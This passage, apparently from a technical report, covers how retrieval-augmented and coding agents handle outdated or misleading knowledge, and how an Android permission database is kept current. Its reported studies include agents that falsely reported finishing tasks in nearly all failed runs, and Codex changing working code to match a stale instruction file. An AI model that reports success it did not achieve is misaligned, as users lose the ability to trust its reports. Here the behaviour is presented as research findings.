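Weng and colleagues also mention earlier trials in which strong models tended to ignore the misleading snippets when the prompt named the intended library or version. This is a good reason to state the target API level in the agent's instructions as well as in the search filter. Removing old definitions before the model reads them is safer still, and systems such as MemStrata try to do this.

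### Diagnosing agents that search the web

These experiments chose the retrieved text by hand. An agent that searches for itself can fail at several points, and its final answer doesn't reveal which one. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, built a set of tools called TREK to find out. They took 144 questions about fast-changing facts from three existing datasets and had 13 models answer them with and without web search:

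| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 35.4% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 17.4% |

All the models in the table ran at a raised reasoning setting. Search helped every model, but even the best one got three in ten questions wrong. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models.

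To explain the wrong answers, TREK runs two diagnostic tests on each one. The retrieval test asks whether the search found the necessary evidence:

1. It checks whether the search returned the source pages that the dataset lists for the question.
2. If any are missing, a judge model extracts the key facts from them and looks for the same facts in the pages that the search did return.
3. If the facts aren't there, the judge reads the search queries. If the queries were reasonable, the search tool gets the blame. Otherwise, the model does, for searching badly.

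The post-retrieval test asks whether the model could use the evidence:

1. The model answers the question again with only the right source pages. If it still gets the answer wrong, it has misread or misunderstood the evidence, which TREK calls an interpretation failure.
2. If it gets the answer right, it tries once more with the right pages and everything else that the original search returned. If it now fails, the other pages distracted it.

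Every wrong answer goes through both tests, so one error can count as both a retrieval failure and a reasoning failure. Two people checked 94 of the diagnoses, and their judgments agreed closely with TREK's (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

For GPT-5.4, 89% of the errors involved a failure after retrieval and 28% involved a failure during or before it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23%. Distraction was the most common problem, as the models often had the right page but were misled by the others. Interpretation failures became more frequent on the harder questions.

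The percentages and significance tests in the paper imply about 18 errors for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the conclusion depends on fewer than 50 errors. Even so, the gap between the two kinds of failure is too wide to be due to chance.

### Reference answers that go out of date

Before running these tests, Hu and colleagues checked whether the model's apparent errors were real. Some were correct answers that didn't match the dataset's reference answer. Of the faulty reference answers, 76% had been right when written but the facts had since changed, 10% were no longer supported by the source page, and 14% were faulty for other reasons.

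The accuracies in the table above are probably somewhat too low because the team calculated them using the original reference answers. When a reference answer is outdated, a model that finds the latest information is marked wrong and a model that remembers the old fact is marked right, so search may have helped more than the table shows.

Any test of current knowledge becomes outdated in this way unless someone maintains it. Questions about software can avoid much of the problem by naming a version. For example, the answer to "Which permission does a new Android app need to read photos?" changes over time, but it stays the same if the question specifies an app targeting API level 33.

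### Does retrieval or reasoning cause more errors?

According to Hu and colleagues, an earlier diagnostic system, DoctorRAG (2026), instead identified retrieval as the main source of errors. They point out that DoctorRAG records only the first faulty step, so when a search misses a page, it attributes the error only to the search, even if the model would have failed with that page.

This can't explain the whole disagreement. Only 28% of GPT-5.4's errors in the TREK test involved a failure before or during retrieval, so recording the first faulty step would still have put the other 72% after retrieval. The rest of the difference must come from the questions, the models or the search tools.

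The search tool makes an enormous difference. GPT-5.4 scored as follows with different tools:

| Search tool | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 16.7% |
| DuckDuckGo | 36.1% | 31.9% |
| Tavily | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Claude's search | 43.1% | 47.2% |
| OpenAI's search | 70.1% | 42.4% |

With three of the four tools, GPT-5.4 did worse than with no search. Replacing Tavily with OpenAI's own search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 29 points, but Qwen's by only two. The finding that reasoning is the bottleneck applies to strong models that already have a good search tool, whereas a team with a weak search tool or a poor index should improve that first. An Android database with exact names and version filters is closer to having a good search tool, because the right entry is relatively easy to find.

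Hu and colleagues also disagree with a study that found reasoning models did as well with irrelevant pages in the context as without them. They attribute the difference to the kind of question. When facts change quickly, the extra pages contain old versions of the answer, which are more confusing than pages about something else.

### Old, irrelevant and false documents

To measure which pages do the most damage, the team built a second benchmark with the same 144 questions and a fixed set of documents for each. Every set contains the right source pages and up to 20 misleading documents, or distractors, of four kinds. The paper's example is a question about the record for Album of the Year wins. The Android examples here are invented:

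| Kind of distractor | Example from the paper | Android equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated: a page that was once correct | A page from before February 2024 says two people are tied with four wins | The 2021 definition of the storage permission |
| Irrelevant: a page that answers a similar question | A 2026 page names the artist with the most wins | The definition for videos instead of photos |
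| Republished: an old page with a new date | The old page about the tie, now with a 2026 date | A 2021 tutorial that a website re-posted in 2026 |
| Fabricated: a copy of the right page with a false answer | A page says someone else has six wins | A forum post that invents a permission |

The first two kinds are real web pages. The team made the other two and gave them implausible web domains, such as one containing the words "totally-real-news". The table shows how three models did as the mixture became harder, with roughly the same number of distractors each time:

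| Added to the right pages | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8 27B | GLM-4.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| Outdated and irrelevant pages | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| All four kinds, with web domains visible | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| All four kinds, with web domains hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

Outdated pages alone lowered these models' scores by only six to seven points, far less than the 55 points that Qwen2.5 7B lost with one old statement in its context. These models are newer and reason before they answer, and their documents had dates. Neither the position of the right page nor the number of outdated pages significantly affected GPT-5.4 mini's score. This conflicts with the earlier finding that more text lowers accuracy, but the test used only 64 questions and a much stronger model.

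Choosing the newest document resolved most conflicts in the older benchmarks that Hu and colleagues examined. They argue that such tests make the problem look easier than it is, because a model can score well by preferring recent pages without judging their content. That strategy fails when old pages are republished.

The models relied heavily on labels such as a page's date and web domain. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping the web domains of correct and false pages lowered it by 23.6 points.

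Part of this reliance may come from the prompt, which told the models to use the documents' dates to put conflicting answers in order. An old page with a new date would mislead a model that followed this instruction. The hardest condition may also be somewhat unfair, because a model may have little basis for choosing between a real page and an altered copy when the domains are hidden. Two people checked 30 questions and could identify the right answer in all of them, but the team couldn't rule out that other questions had become impossible to answer.

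### What reduced the errors

The team tried three ways of helping the models:

- **Reranking** scores each document by how well it matches the question and how recent it is, and passes on the top ten.
- **Filtering** has the model itself discard documents that are irrelevant, outdated or untrustworthy, and then answer from the rest.
- **Structured evidence** has the model extract the answer that each document supports, along with the supporting passage, and then compare the answers.

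| GPT-5.4 mini | Outdated pages | Outdated and irrelevant | All four, domains visible | All four, domains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 64.6% | 55.6% | 43.1% | 34.0% |
| Reranking | 62.5% | 54.9% | 40.3% | 33.3% |
| Filtering | 62.5% | 52.8% | 57.6% | 43.1% |
| Structured evidence | 62.5% | 56.9% | 35.4% | 34.7% |

Filtering was the only method that clearly helped, and only when the context contained false pages. When the domains were visible, it recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Qwen3.8 27B showed the same pattern, with accuracy rising from 43.1% to 59.0%. The paper gives contradictory figures for GLM-4.7 Flash, so it is unclear whether filtering helped that model. No method restored a model to the accuracy it had when given only the right pages.

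Filtering helps because it makes the model judge each document separately before it starts on the answer. It adds no information, since the model and documents are the same. Hu and colleagues conclude that models can judge evidence better than they usually do, but don't make full use of this ability unless asked. The self-check in the coding experiment worked in much the same way, by turning part of the task into a question about a specific text.

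Reranking probably failed because it favors recent pages and close matches to the question, and the distractors can be either. A republished page has a recent date, and a fabricated page matches the question as well as the page it copies.

When the only bad pages were outdated or irrelevant, filtering made the answers slightly worse, perhaps because the model sometimes discarded useful documents. A database of official definitions should contain no fabricated pages, so a second model call to filter its results may not be worthwhile. Exact filters on name and API level can narrow the results without relying on the model's judgment. An agent that also reads forums and blogs has more to gain from filtering with a model.

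### When a model should distrust a retrieved text

Training or instructing a model to follow whatever text it receives would be a mistake, because the model would then accept false definitions as well as new ones. In the experiment with numbered statements, the prompt told the models to use only the supplied text, and they answered that the capital of France was Harare.

Which source to believe depends on how reliable each one is. Let t be the probability that the retrieved text is right and m the probability that the model's parametric knowledge is right. Suppose they contradict each other, exactly one of them is right, and they make mistakes independently. Then the probability that the text is right is

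t(1 − m) / ( t(1 − m) + m(1 − t) )

The first term is the probability that the text is right and the model wrong, and the last term is the reverse. These are two invented cases:

| Case | t | m | Probability that the text is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official definition for the right API level, about a rule that changed recently | 0.99 | 0.60 | 98.5% |
| Undated forum post, about a rule that has been stable for years | 0.60 | 0.95 | 7.3% |

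The model should follow the text in the first case, however confident it is about the old rule. In the second, it should keep its own answer or look for a better source. It therefore needs information about where a text came from, which version the text describes and whether the subject changes over time.

When facts go out of date, a retrieved page and the model's memory are often not independent sources. If a tutorial from 2021 agrees with what the model remembers, the model may treat this as confirmation. But the model probably learned the rule from similar tutorials, so if the rule has since changed, both would be wrong for the same reason. Their agreement should count for little against a current official definition.

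An agent's prompt can reflect these differences. For entries from the Android database, it can state that the definitions apply to the project's API level and override what the model remembers. For web pages, it can tell the model to check the source and date and to look for an official definition before acting. If an official definition contradicts a widely known rule, the agent can follow the official definition and report the contradiction, source and API level in its reply, so that a programmer can spot a faulty database entry.

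## Does an agent look up a definition when it needs to?

Most experiments in the previous section gave the model the right text, but an agent usually has to fetch it. At each step, it can call a search tool or rely on what it already has, either parametric knowledge or the notes and earlier tool calls in its context. If it relies on an outdated definition instead of searching, even a perfect database won't help.

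### Memory or search

Because every search has a cost, an agent should search only when

q × r × L > c

Here q is the probability that the remembered answer is wrong, r is the probability that a search would lead the agent to the right one, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the effort of searching, in the same units. Suppose a wrong permission takes 20 extra tool calls to find and fix, a search takes one call, and r is 0.9. Searching is then worthwhile whenever q is above 1/18, or about 6%. These numbers are invented, but q is probably above such a low threshold for many rules that change with Android versions.

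It is hard to estimate q because a change in the world doesn't alter a model's weights, so the model produces an outdated answer as fluently as a current one. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, note that a model may repeat an outdated answer with confidence, so a system that searches only when confidence is low will miss it. They labelled 3,511 questions by whether the answer had changed after each model's cutoff and trained a simple classifier to predict this from the model's internal activations. The signal it used was distinct from whether the model was right or unsure. Models may have learned which kinds of facts tend to change, but their confidence doesn't reflect this.

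Models notice missing knowledge more easily than outdated knowledge. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models 400 multiple-choice questions, some about well-known facts and some about news from after the models' cutoffs. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for over 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched for 20% of the news questions and often declined to answer instead. A news question may concern an event the model has never seen, whereas the model already has a familiar answer to a question about Android's photo permission. In the library tests described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never used its search tool, and had no reason to, since the functions it wrote were familiar.

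Studies disagree on whether agents seek help more often when they need it. In *Search2Skill* (2026), four Qwen3 models searched 27 to 36 percentage points more often on science questions they went on to get wrong than on those they got right. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (Su, Long and colleagues, 2026) found no such difference with skills, which are packages of instructions and documentation. An agent sees a skill's name and description and can choose to open the rest. Eight models opened a skill in 36.9% of the tasks they could solve without help and in 36.9% of those they couldn't. GPT-5.4 did slightly better, at 34.4% and 40.2%.

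The second study comes closer to measuring need because it used separate runs to find which tasks each model could solve alone. GPT-5.4 was much better at recognising relevance. It opened a skill 36.6% of the time when the search had found the right one and 3.6% of the time when it hadn't. Training agents to search more doesn't solve the problem either. According to *AdaSearch* (2025), Search-R1 searches too often, and penalising searches during training makes agents search too little.

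### Vercel's test on Next.js 16

Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* (January 2026) tested whether a coding agent would use documentation that was available but optional. Vercel develops Next.js, a framework for building websites. Version 16 introduced functions such as `connection()` and `forbidden()` that were missing from the models' training data. An agent passed a task if its code built and passed both the tests and automatic checks for likely mistakes.

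| Documentation | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Available as a skill | 53% |
| Available as a skill, with an instruction to use it | 79% |
| Index of the documentation always in the context | 100% |

When the documentation was available as an optional skill, the agent never opened it in 56% of cases. Instructing the agent to use the skill raised use to over 95%, but the results depended on the wording. When told that it must use the skill, the agent read the documentation first and missed details of the project. In one task it wrote the page correctly but left out a required change to a configuration file. When told to explore the project first and then open the skill, it got both right.

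The index was an 8 KB list of the documentation files for the project's version of Next.js. Vercel put it in `AGENTS.md`, a file of project instructions that coding agents load automatically. The index lists file names, so the agent still has to open the files. Vercel is therefore only partly right when it attributes the perfect score in part to the agent never having to choose whether to look something up. Vercel also added a line telling the agent to rely on the documentation over its training, so the test can't separate the effect of the index from that of the instruction.

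The pass rates are all consistent with a set of 19 tasks, where 53% would be ten tasks and 79% would be fifteen. The agent opened the optional skill in 44% of cases, so failure to open it doesn't fully explain why the skill brought no gain. Perhaps the agent opened it mostly for tasks it would have passed anyway, or random variation hid a gain of one or two tasks. Vercel has an interest in how well agents write Next.js code, but it had expected skills to work best, and the result contradicted that.

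### Other tests of optional documentation

An independent test also found that an agent often left skills unopened, but with a smaller effect on the pass rate. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 84 tasks, each with skills that people had written for that task. Claude opened at least one skill in 62% of runs and all the relevant ones in 49%. It passed 51.2% of tasks, compared with about 35% without skills and 55.4% when told to load every skill. Optional skills therefore raised the pass rate by about 16 points, about four fewer than when Claude was told to load them all. Adding irrelevant skills to the list lowered the pass rate to 43.5%.

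Kimi K2.5 opened skills in 86% of runs, and forcing it to load them made no difference. In a much smaller test, *mimeo* (2026) found that an agent opened an optional skill in 5 of 16 runs.

The more lookups a task needs, the more likely an agent is to miss one. Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Skill Roulette* that if a job needs four skills and the agent opens each with a probability of 0.6, it opens all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). This assumes that the four choices are independent and that the agent can't recover later from a missed one.

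Google had far better results with a skill for its own Gemini API, which raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on 117 coding tasks from 28.2% to 96.6%, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. The model must have used the skill in at least two thirds of the tasks to improve that much. Newer Gemini models gained far more than older ones. Google was testing its own skill on its own models, but the result shows that agents don't always ignore optional documentation.

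Vercel has since tested newer agents. On its Next.js results page in November 2026, five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, passed every task without the bundled documentation. With the documentation, GPT-6 Astra rose from 93% to 100% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 82% to 100%. The scoring is generous, since an agent passes a task if any of four attempts succeeds. The newest models may have learned Next.js 16 in training, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would handle an API that changed last week.

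### When the tools change without warning

An agent can also rely on outdated knowledge that it gathered itself. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each with two versions that differ in one detail:

| What changes | Version A | Version B | Does the tool definition show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a field | `attendees` | `guests` | Yes |
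| Structure | `end_time` | `duration_minutes` | Yes |
| Allowed values | `urgent` to `low` | `p0` to `p3` | Yes |
| Order of priorities | 1 is highest | 4 is highest | No |
| Numbering of weekdays | 0 is Monday | 0 is Sunday | No |
| Numbering of months | 1 is January | 0 is January | No |
| Unit of duration | Minutes | Seconds | No |

An eighth change, to who receives an email reply by default, caused no failures, because the agents always set this themselves.

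An agent first completed a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and then received a similar one in the same conversation. The service stayed the same in the valid-experience condition and switched versions between the two tasks in the out-of-date condition. A third condition had no earlier task. The experiment tested six models and ran each version change in both directions, from A to B and from B to A.

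The changes produced no error messages. If an agent sent `attendees` to a service that expected `guests`, the service returned a success response and stored a meeting without participants. The agent could always search the current documentation or read back the stored meeting.

In some runs the documentation was incomplete: it might say that priority is a number from 1 to 4 without saying which end is highest. The user's first request explained this, and the second didn't. These are the success rates on the second task:

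| Documentation and change | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete, meaning of a number | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete, field or value that only the documentation lists | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete, field or value that the tool definition also lists | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Complete, meaning of a number | 88% | 100% | 42% |

When the documentation was incomplete, agents without experience had to guess whether January was month 0 or month 1. They were right in every run when it was month 1 and in 40% of runs when it was month 0. Agents with out-of-date experience did worse because their first attempt always used the old meaning.

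When the documentation was complete, one search was enough to find the answer. Inexperienced agents searched in every run when only the documentation listed the fields, and in 70% of runs when the meaning of a number had changed. Experienced agents searched in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. Even when the new definition was in their context, experienced agents often copied the old call. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noted that the tool no longer listed `duration_minutes` and used it anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before."

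The agents then usually reported that they had finished the task, so a user would have learned of the mistake only when nobody came to the meeting. They reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation and in 92% of failed runs with incomplete documentation.

Models varied widely around the average. When the definition showed the change or the documentation explained it, the success rate with out-of-date experience ranged from 5% for MiniMax-M3 to 100% for Qwen3.8-Flash. Qwen also used the old form in 88% of its first attempts, but it always read back the result and corrected the mistake.

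### Notes and repeated use

Agents often save experience for later sessions, so the team also tested tasks that were nearly impossible without that saved experience. For example, the user might call two people "my review panel" in the first request and ask for a meeting with the panel in the second.

| Where the agent kept its experience | Success if still valid | Success if out of date |
|---|---|---|
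| Earlier conversation | 100% | 47% |
| Notes the agent wrote, loaded whole | 99% | 72% |
| The three notes that best matched the task | 96% | 76% |
| Notes and a reusable script | 91% | 61% |

The third row covers RAG over the agent's own notes. The agents usually got the people right but often wrote to the old field, because their notes recorded that field along with the names. A system that saves these notes needs to store the tool's version with each note and check it later. Putting the version next to the notes without checking it narrowed the gap between valid and out-of-date experience only from 27 points to 20.

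The success rate of out-of-date runs fell as the number of earlier tasks in the conversation grew, from 46% with one earlier task to 33% with three and 26% with ten.

Xu and colleagues also replaced the agent's first task with a history they had written, in which the agent checked its result by reading it back. Success with out-of-date experience rose to 88% because the agents copied the check along with the call, so a benchmark that uses such histories would miss most of the problem.

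The experiment was limited to small, invented services that each differed in only one detail, and to agents running in a very simple loop. The team did not test Claude, GPT or Gemini models, which might check their work more often.

### When an outdated instruction causes a visible error

Outdated instructions did much less damage in a study of real software projects. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) identified three projects whose instruction files pointed to a path that had since moved. Over 732 runs, they asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to fix 22 bugs with the outdated line, a corrected one or neither.

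| Outdated line | Runs that used the old path |
|---|---|
| Command for running tests | 78 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 |
| Location of a file | 0 of 84 |

None of the tasks needed the file in the last row. The agents followed an outdated line when it described something the task required, and they seldom said where the path came from.

In 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path, the agent found the current one, typically within two more calls. It fixed the bug in nearly every run. Only Sonnet did measurably more work, and only on the test command, where it made 7.8 tool calls per run instead of 5.8. That difference isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Deleting the line that gave the test command didn't reduce the work, because Sonnet then had to figure out how to run the tests.

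These agents recovered because the old folder no longer existed and the output showed this. Even so, the error was easy to miss because the agents usually piped the output through `tail` or `head` to shorten it, so the shell reported success although no tests had run. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated test command, its first check of the fix ran no tests. No agent corrected the instruction file in any of the 732 runs, so the next agent would have the same problem.

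The calendar service gave no such clue, since it replied to an outdated call just as it did to a correct one. Real services often do the same. SilentProbe, a study that Xu and colleagues cite, examined rules in the documentation of working APIs. Of the 61 rules stated only in prose, 44 failed silently when a request broke them, compared with none of the 111 rules that a program could check.

An agent can also notice a contradiction and still follow the outdated source. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 projects whose instruction file specified one convention while the code used another, such as `print` instead of logging. Neither convention causes an error. Claude Code and Codex CLI followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex changed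 working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, which broke the project's original tests 17 times.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the order of priority that models learn in training. The model receives the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output, which it learns to rank lower as a protection against malicious text. Retrieved definitions are also tool output, so an old line in a project's instructions that recommends `READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE` could override a correct definition that the agent has just looked up.

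Adding one sentence to the user's instruction file, saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation, raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. A similar sentence could give precedence to official definitions for the project's API level, though nobody in these studies tested that.

### What makes an agent check

Xu and colleagues tried several additions to the second task, always with outdated experience in the conversation. For comparison, agents with valid experience made about three model calls per task.

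| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% | 4.0 and 4.8 |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | | 3.9 |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation | 29% | | 4.0 |
| The same instruction next to the request | 99% | 25% | 3.7 and 5.1 |
| The documentation itself next to the request | 99% | | 2.9 |
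| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 69% | 6.5 and 10.6 |
| Service returns what it stored | 79% | | 4.6 |

Where two numbers of calls appear, the second is for incomplete documentation.

The position of an instruction strongly affected whether agents followed it. They followed the system prompt's instruction to read the documentation in 98% of first tasks but only 4% of second ones, when they could copy their own earlier successful call. Vercel's always-visible index worked on single tasks, but it might therefore work less well late in a long session. A harness can reduce this risk by adding the index or the current definition to each new request.

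Reading the documentation adds little work even when it is unnecessary. For agents whose experience was still valid, the instruction raised the number of calls from 2.9 to 3.6 per task and the input text by 40%. But a search can't help if the answer isn't in the documentation. In that case, r in the formula above is close to zero, and success rose only from 23% to 25%.

An index in the context also has to stay current. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a software project with a short rule file that was always in the context and 34 detailed documents that agents fetched on demand. The rule file included a table showing which specialised agent to use for which files. Agents searched the documents 1,478 times in 218 of the project's 283 sessions, so fetching on demand can become routine. At least twice, an outdated document led an agent to write code that conflicted with recent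 changes. The code looked correct, and the errors appeared only in testing. The paper reports one developer's experience and has no comparison group.

Unlike an instruction, an explicit error adds no overhead until something goes wrong. A service could reject fields it doesn't recognise, although Xu and colleagues did not test this. Software that runs an agent's commands could treat "no tests ran" as a failure. Tool designers can also put the meaning of a value into the definition, for example by using "highest" instead of 4.

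Checking the stored result is the best option when the documentation may be incomplete. Among runs that made an outdated call with complete documentation, 94 of the 97 that then checked the stored result corrected the mistake, while 183 of the 184 that didn't check failed. Real agents rarely seem to do this with documentation. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) examined 3,033 cases of coding agents reading or writing documentation and did not observe the step in which a developer checks the result. Having the service return the stored record automatically helps less. When it did, most of the remaining failures came from agents that received a record with the wrong contents and did nothing.

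An Android app for API level 36 that declares only the old storage permission, `READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE`, still builds and installs even though the permission no longer works, so the agent gets no error that would prompt a search. The harness can check every permission in the manifest against the permission database and stop the build with an error if one no longer applies at the target level. The agent can then install the app on a test device running that version and check that it can open a photo.

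## How is the database kept current when the platform changes every year?

A build check that compares an app's permissions with a database is only as reliable as that database, and every Android release makes some entries outdated. Someone has to find out what changed, update those entries and keep the old versions for apps that still need them.

### Android's release cycle

The current yearly release, Android 17, is API level 37, and Android 18 will be level 38. In October 2024, Google announced that it would add smaller releases with new functions for programmers. According to McCullough (2024), in *More frequent Android SDK releases*, 2025 would have a major release in the second quarter and a minor one in the fourth. (An SDK, or software development kit, contains the tools and definitions that programmers use to build apps.)

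Minor releases arrive in quarterly platform releases (QPRs), the updates phones receive between major versions. *Android 17 QPR2 is here* (Bonggolto, 2026) reported the second QPR of Android 17 on 10 November 2026. That release has SDK version 37.2, according to *Google releases Android 17 QPR2 source code* (Keverenge, 2026).

Before each major release, Google publishes test versions called betas. At a point called Platform Stability it locks the API, so that function names and parameters no longer change. Sharma (2026), in *Google just changed how Android 18 will be released*, gives most of these dates:

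| Stage | Android 17 | Android 18 |
|---|---|---|
| First beta | Mid-February 2026 | December 2026 |
| Platform Stability | 26 March 2026 | February 2027 (planned) |
| Stable release | 16 June 2026 | Second quarter of 2027 (planned) |

*The Third Beta of Android 17* (McCullough, 2026) confirms the March date. A database team therefore had 82 days between the API lock and the release to prepare its update.

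Android 18's betas arrive about every two weeks instead of monthly, so draft definitions can change more often. A database can store them early, but it should label them as drafts and leave them out of ordinary searches.

### Why old definitions have to stay

Every Android app declares a minimum API level, the oldest version it can run on, and a target level, the version its developers designed and tested it for. In Android Developers' *Support different platform versions*, Google recommends supporting about 90% of active devices while targeting the latest version. An app with a minimum of 31 and a target of 37 has to work on seven API levels, and its programmers may need the API definitions for all of them.

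Google rarely removes functions from Android. The manifest reference *&lt;uses-sdk&gt;* from Android Developers explains that most changes add or replace functions, and that the old ones are deprecated but stay available to existing apps. An agent maintaining an old app will keep finding deprecated functions in the code, so it needs their definitions too.

Some new rules depend on the app's target level and others on the phone's Android version. A table of Android 17's changes marks each one as affecting all apps or only those that target Android 17. For example, only apps that target Android 17 must declare the feature `android.hardware.npu` to use a phone's neural processing unit, a chip for AI calculations.

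Android 17 QPR2 changed how Android delivers self-broadcasts, which are messages that an app sends to itself. Apps could previously keep themselves running in the background by sending these messages repeatedly. According to Android Developers' *Release notes* (2026), the change applies to every app on a phone with QPR2, whatever its target level.

Each entry needs two version ranges, one for the app's target and one for the phone. If an agent is fixing an app that targets level 34 and the database filters only on 34, the agent won't see the rule about self-broadcasts, even though the rule applies to the app on every phone with QPR2. The phone's range also needs the decimal, because phones can run minor versions and a whole number can't distinguish 37.0 from 37.2. Apps can't target minor versions, so their range needs only whole numbers.

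### Finding out what changed

The simplest way to detect changes is to compare the old specification with the new one, entry by entry. For each entry, a program computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes whenever the text does. Names found only in the new specification were added, and names found only in the old one were removed. If a name appears in both with different fingerprints, its definition changed. The program should ignore spacing and page layout when it computes the fingerprint, or a redesign of the website would make every entry look changed.

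Google publishes an API diff report that lists the differences between two Android versions. But comparing names and parameters can miss changes in what an existing function does. For example, `sendUssdRequest()` sends service codes such as `*21#` to the phone network. On Android 17 QPR2, an app that has only the `CALL_PHONE` permission can no longer use it to set up call forwarding, because Google restricted this to prevent fraud.

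The release notes describe this restriction and the new treatment of self-broadcasts, but also state that QPR2 has "no planned behavior changes". A team that skipped minor releases because of that statement would have at least two outdated rules in its database. The program that looks for changes should therefore also read the release notes and the lists of behaviour changes.

Google's documentation also has gaps. CommonsWare's *Random Musings on the Android 17 Beta 3* (2026) reports that many changes in that beta's diff report seemed to be undocumented. Beta 3 locked the API, and the post describes it as possibly the biggest of the test versions.

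*Bamboo* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to read the source code of each Java method in the Android SDK and judge whether it requires a permission. For selected methods, a model then writes a small test, which the team runs on an emulated phone. For Android 15, Bamboo found 3,100 methods that require a permission but whose online documentation doesn't declare it in the standard form. The count depends partly on the model's judgment, but a gap this large means that even a perfect copy of the official manual would leave out many permission requirements.

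Reading the source code would fill some of these gaps, but the code arrives late. Google now publishes the full platform code only twice a year. Phones received QPR2 on 10 November, and Keverenge reported the release of its source code on 4 December. That release was also the first to include QPR1's changes, which had come out in September. A database built only from source code would have been more than three weeks late for QPR2 and at least two months late for QPR1.

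### Applying an update

Suppose a database has 50,000 current entries, and a major release changes 4,900 of them, removes 100 and adds 1,500. These numbers are invented. The update has six steps:

1. **Split:** The program splits the changed and new pages into entries, which gives 6,400.
2. **Embed:** It computes embeddings for those 6,400. A full rebuild would compute 51,400.
3. **Close:** It sets the last valid version of the 4,900 old definitions and the 100 removed ones. They stay in the database for apps and phones on older versions.
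4. **Delete:** It deletes entries that never described a released version, such as a beta function that Google withdrew before the stable release.
5. **Test:** The team runs test questions on a copy of the updated database.
6. **Publish:** All searches switch to the new copy at the same moment.

Publishing in one step avoids two errors. If the program closed the old definitions first and added the new ones an hour later, searches in between would find no definition for the new version. If it added the new ones first, searches would find two definitions that both appear current. Keeping the previous copy for a while lets the team switch back if the update is faulty.

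A file-permission change in Android 18 shows how closing an entry works. Android currently grants some file permissions automatically when an app shares content with another app or passes it a task such as taking a photo. Apps that target Android 18 (level 38) will have to grant these permissions explicitly. The old rule's entry therefore gets 37 as its last target level, and the new rule's entry gets 38 as its first. An agent working on an app that targets 37 will still find the old rule after the update.

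### Deletions in a graph index

In a graph index such as HNSW, deleting an entry also deletes its links to other entries. If entry C is linked only to B, then once B is deleted, searches can no longer reach C. The agent will never receive C, even though it is still in the database and its text is correct, and nothing reports an error.

Most systems mark an outdated entry as deleted instead of removing it from the search graph. Searches can still pass through it but don't return it. The marked entries use memory and slow down searches, because each query still has to be compared with some of them. If each of five betas replaced 2,000 draft entries, the index would hold 10,000 marked entries by the time of the release, or about 15% of a graph that also holds 56,400 live ones. Other systems remove the entry and link its neighbours to one another. Either way, the index slowly gets worse, so a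 team should rebuild it from time to time.

Closed entries cause less trouble because they stay in the graph, and the version filter controls whether a search returns them. A database of this size also doesn't need a graph, as calculated earlier.

### Changing the embedding model

Switching to a new embedding model affects every entry in the database, while a new platform release affects only some. Each model learns its own way to represent meaning as numbers, so the first number in one model's embedding doesn't correspond to the first number in another's.

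Suppose a new model gives a question the embedding (0, 4, 3) and the matching definition (0, 3, 4). Their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If the old model had given the same definition the embedding (4, 3, 0), its similarity to the new question would be 12/25, or 0.48. The definition would drop in the ranking although neither its text nor the question had changed. If both models produce embeddings of the same length, the database can't detect the mix-up.

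The team therefore has to embed every entry again, including the closed ones. At 200 tokens each, the 56,400 entries come to about 11 million tokens, which is a small job. Re-embedding the 21 million Wikipedia blocks used in the 2020 RAG experiments would be a large one. The safe method is to build a second index with the new model, run the same test questions on both indexes, and then switch. Storing the embedding model's name with the index lets the search software reject queries embedded with a different model.

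### Copies outside the database

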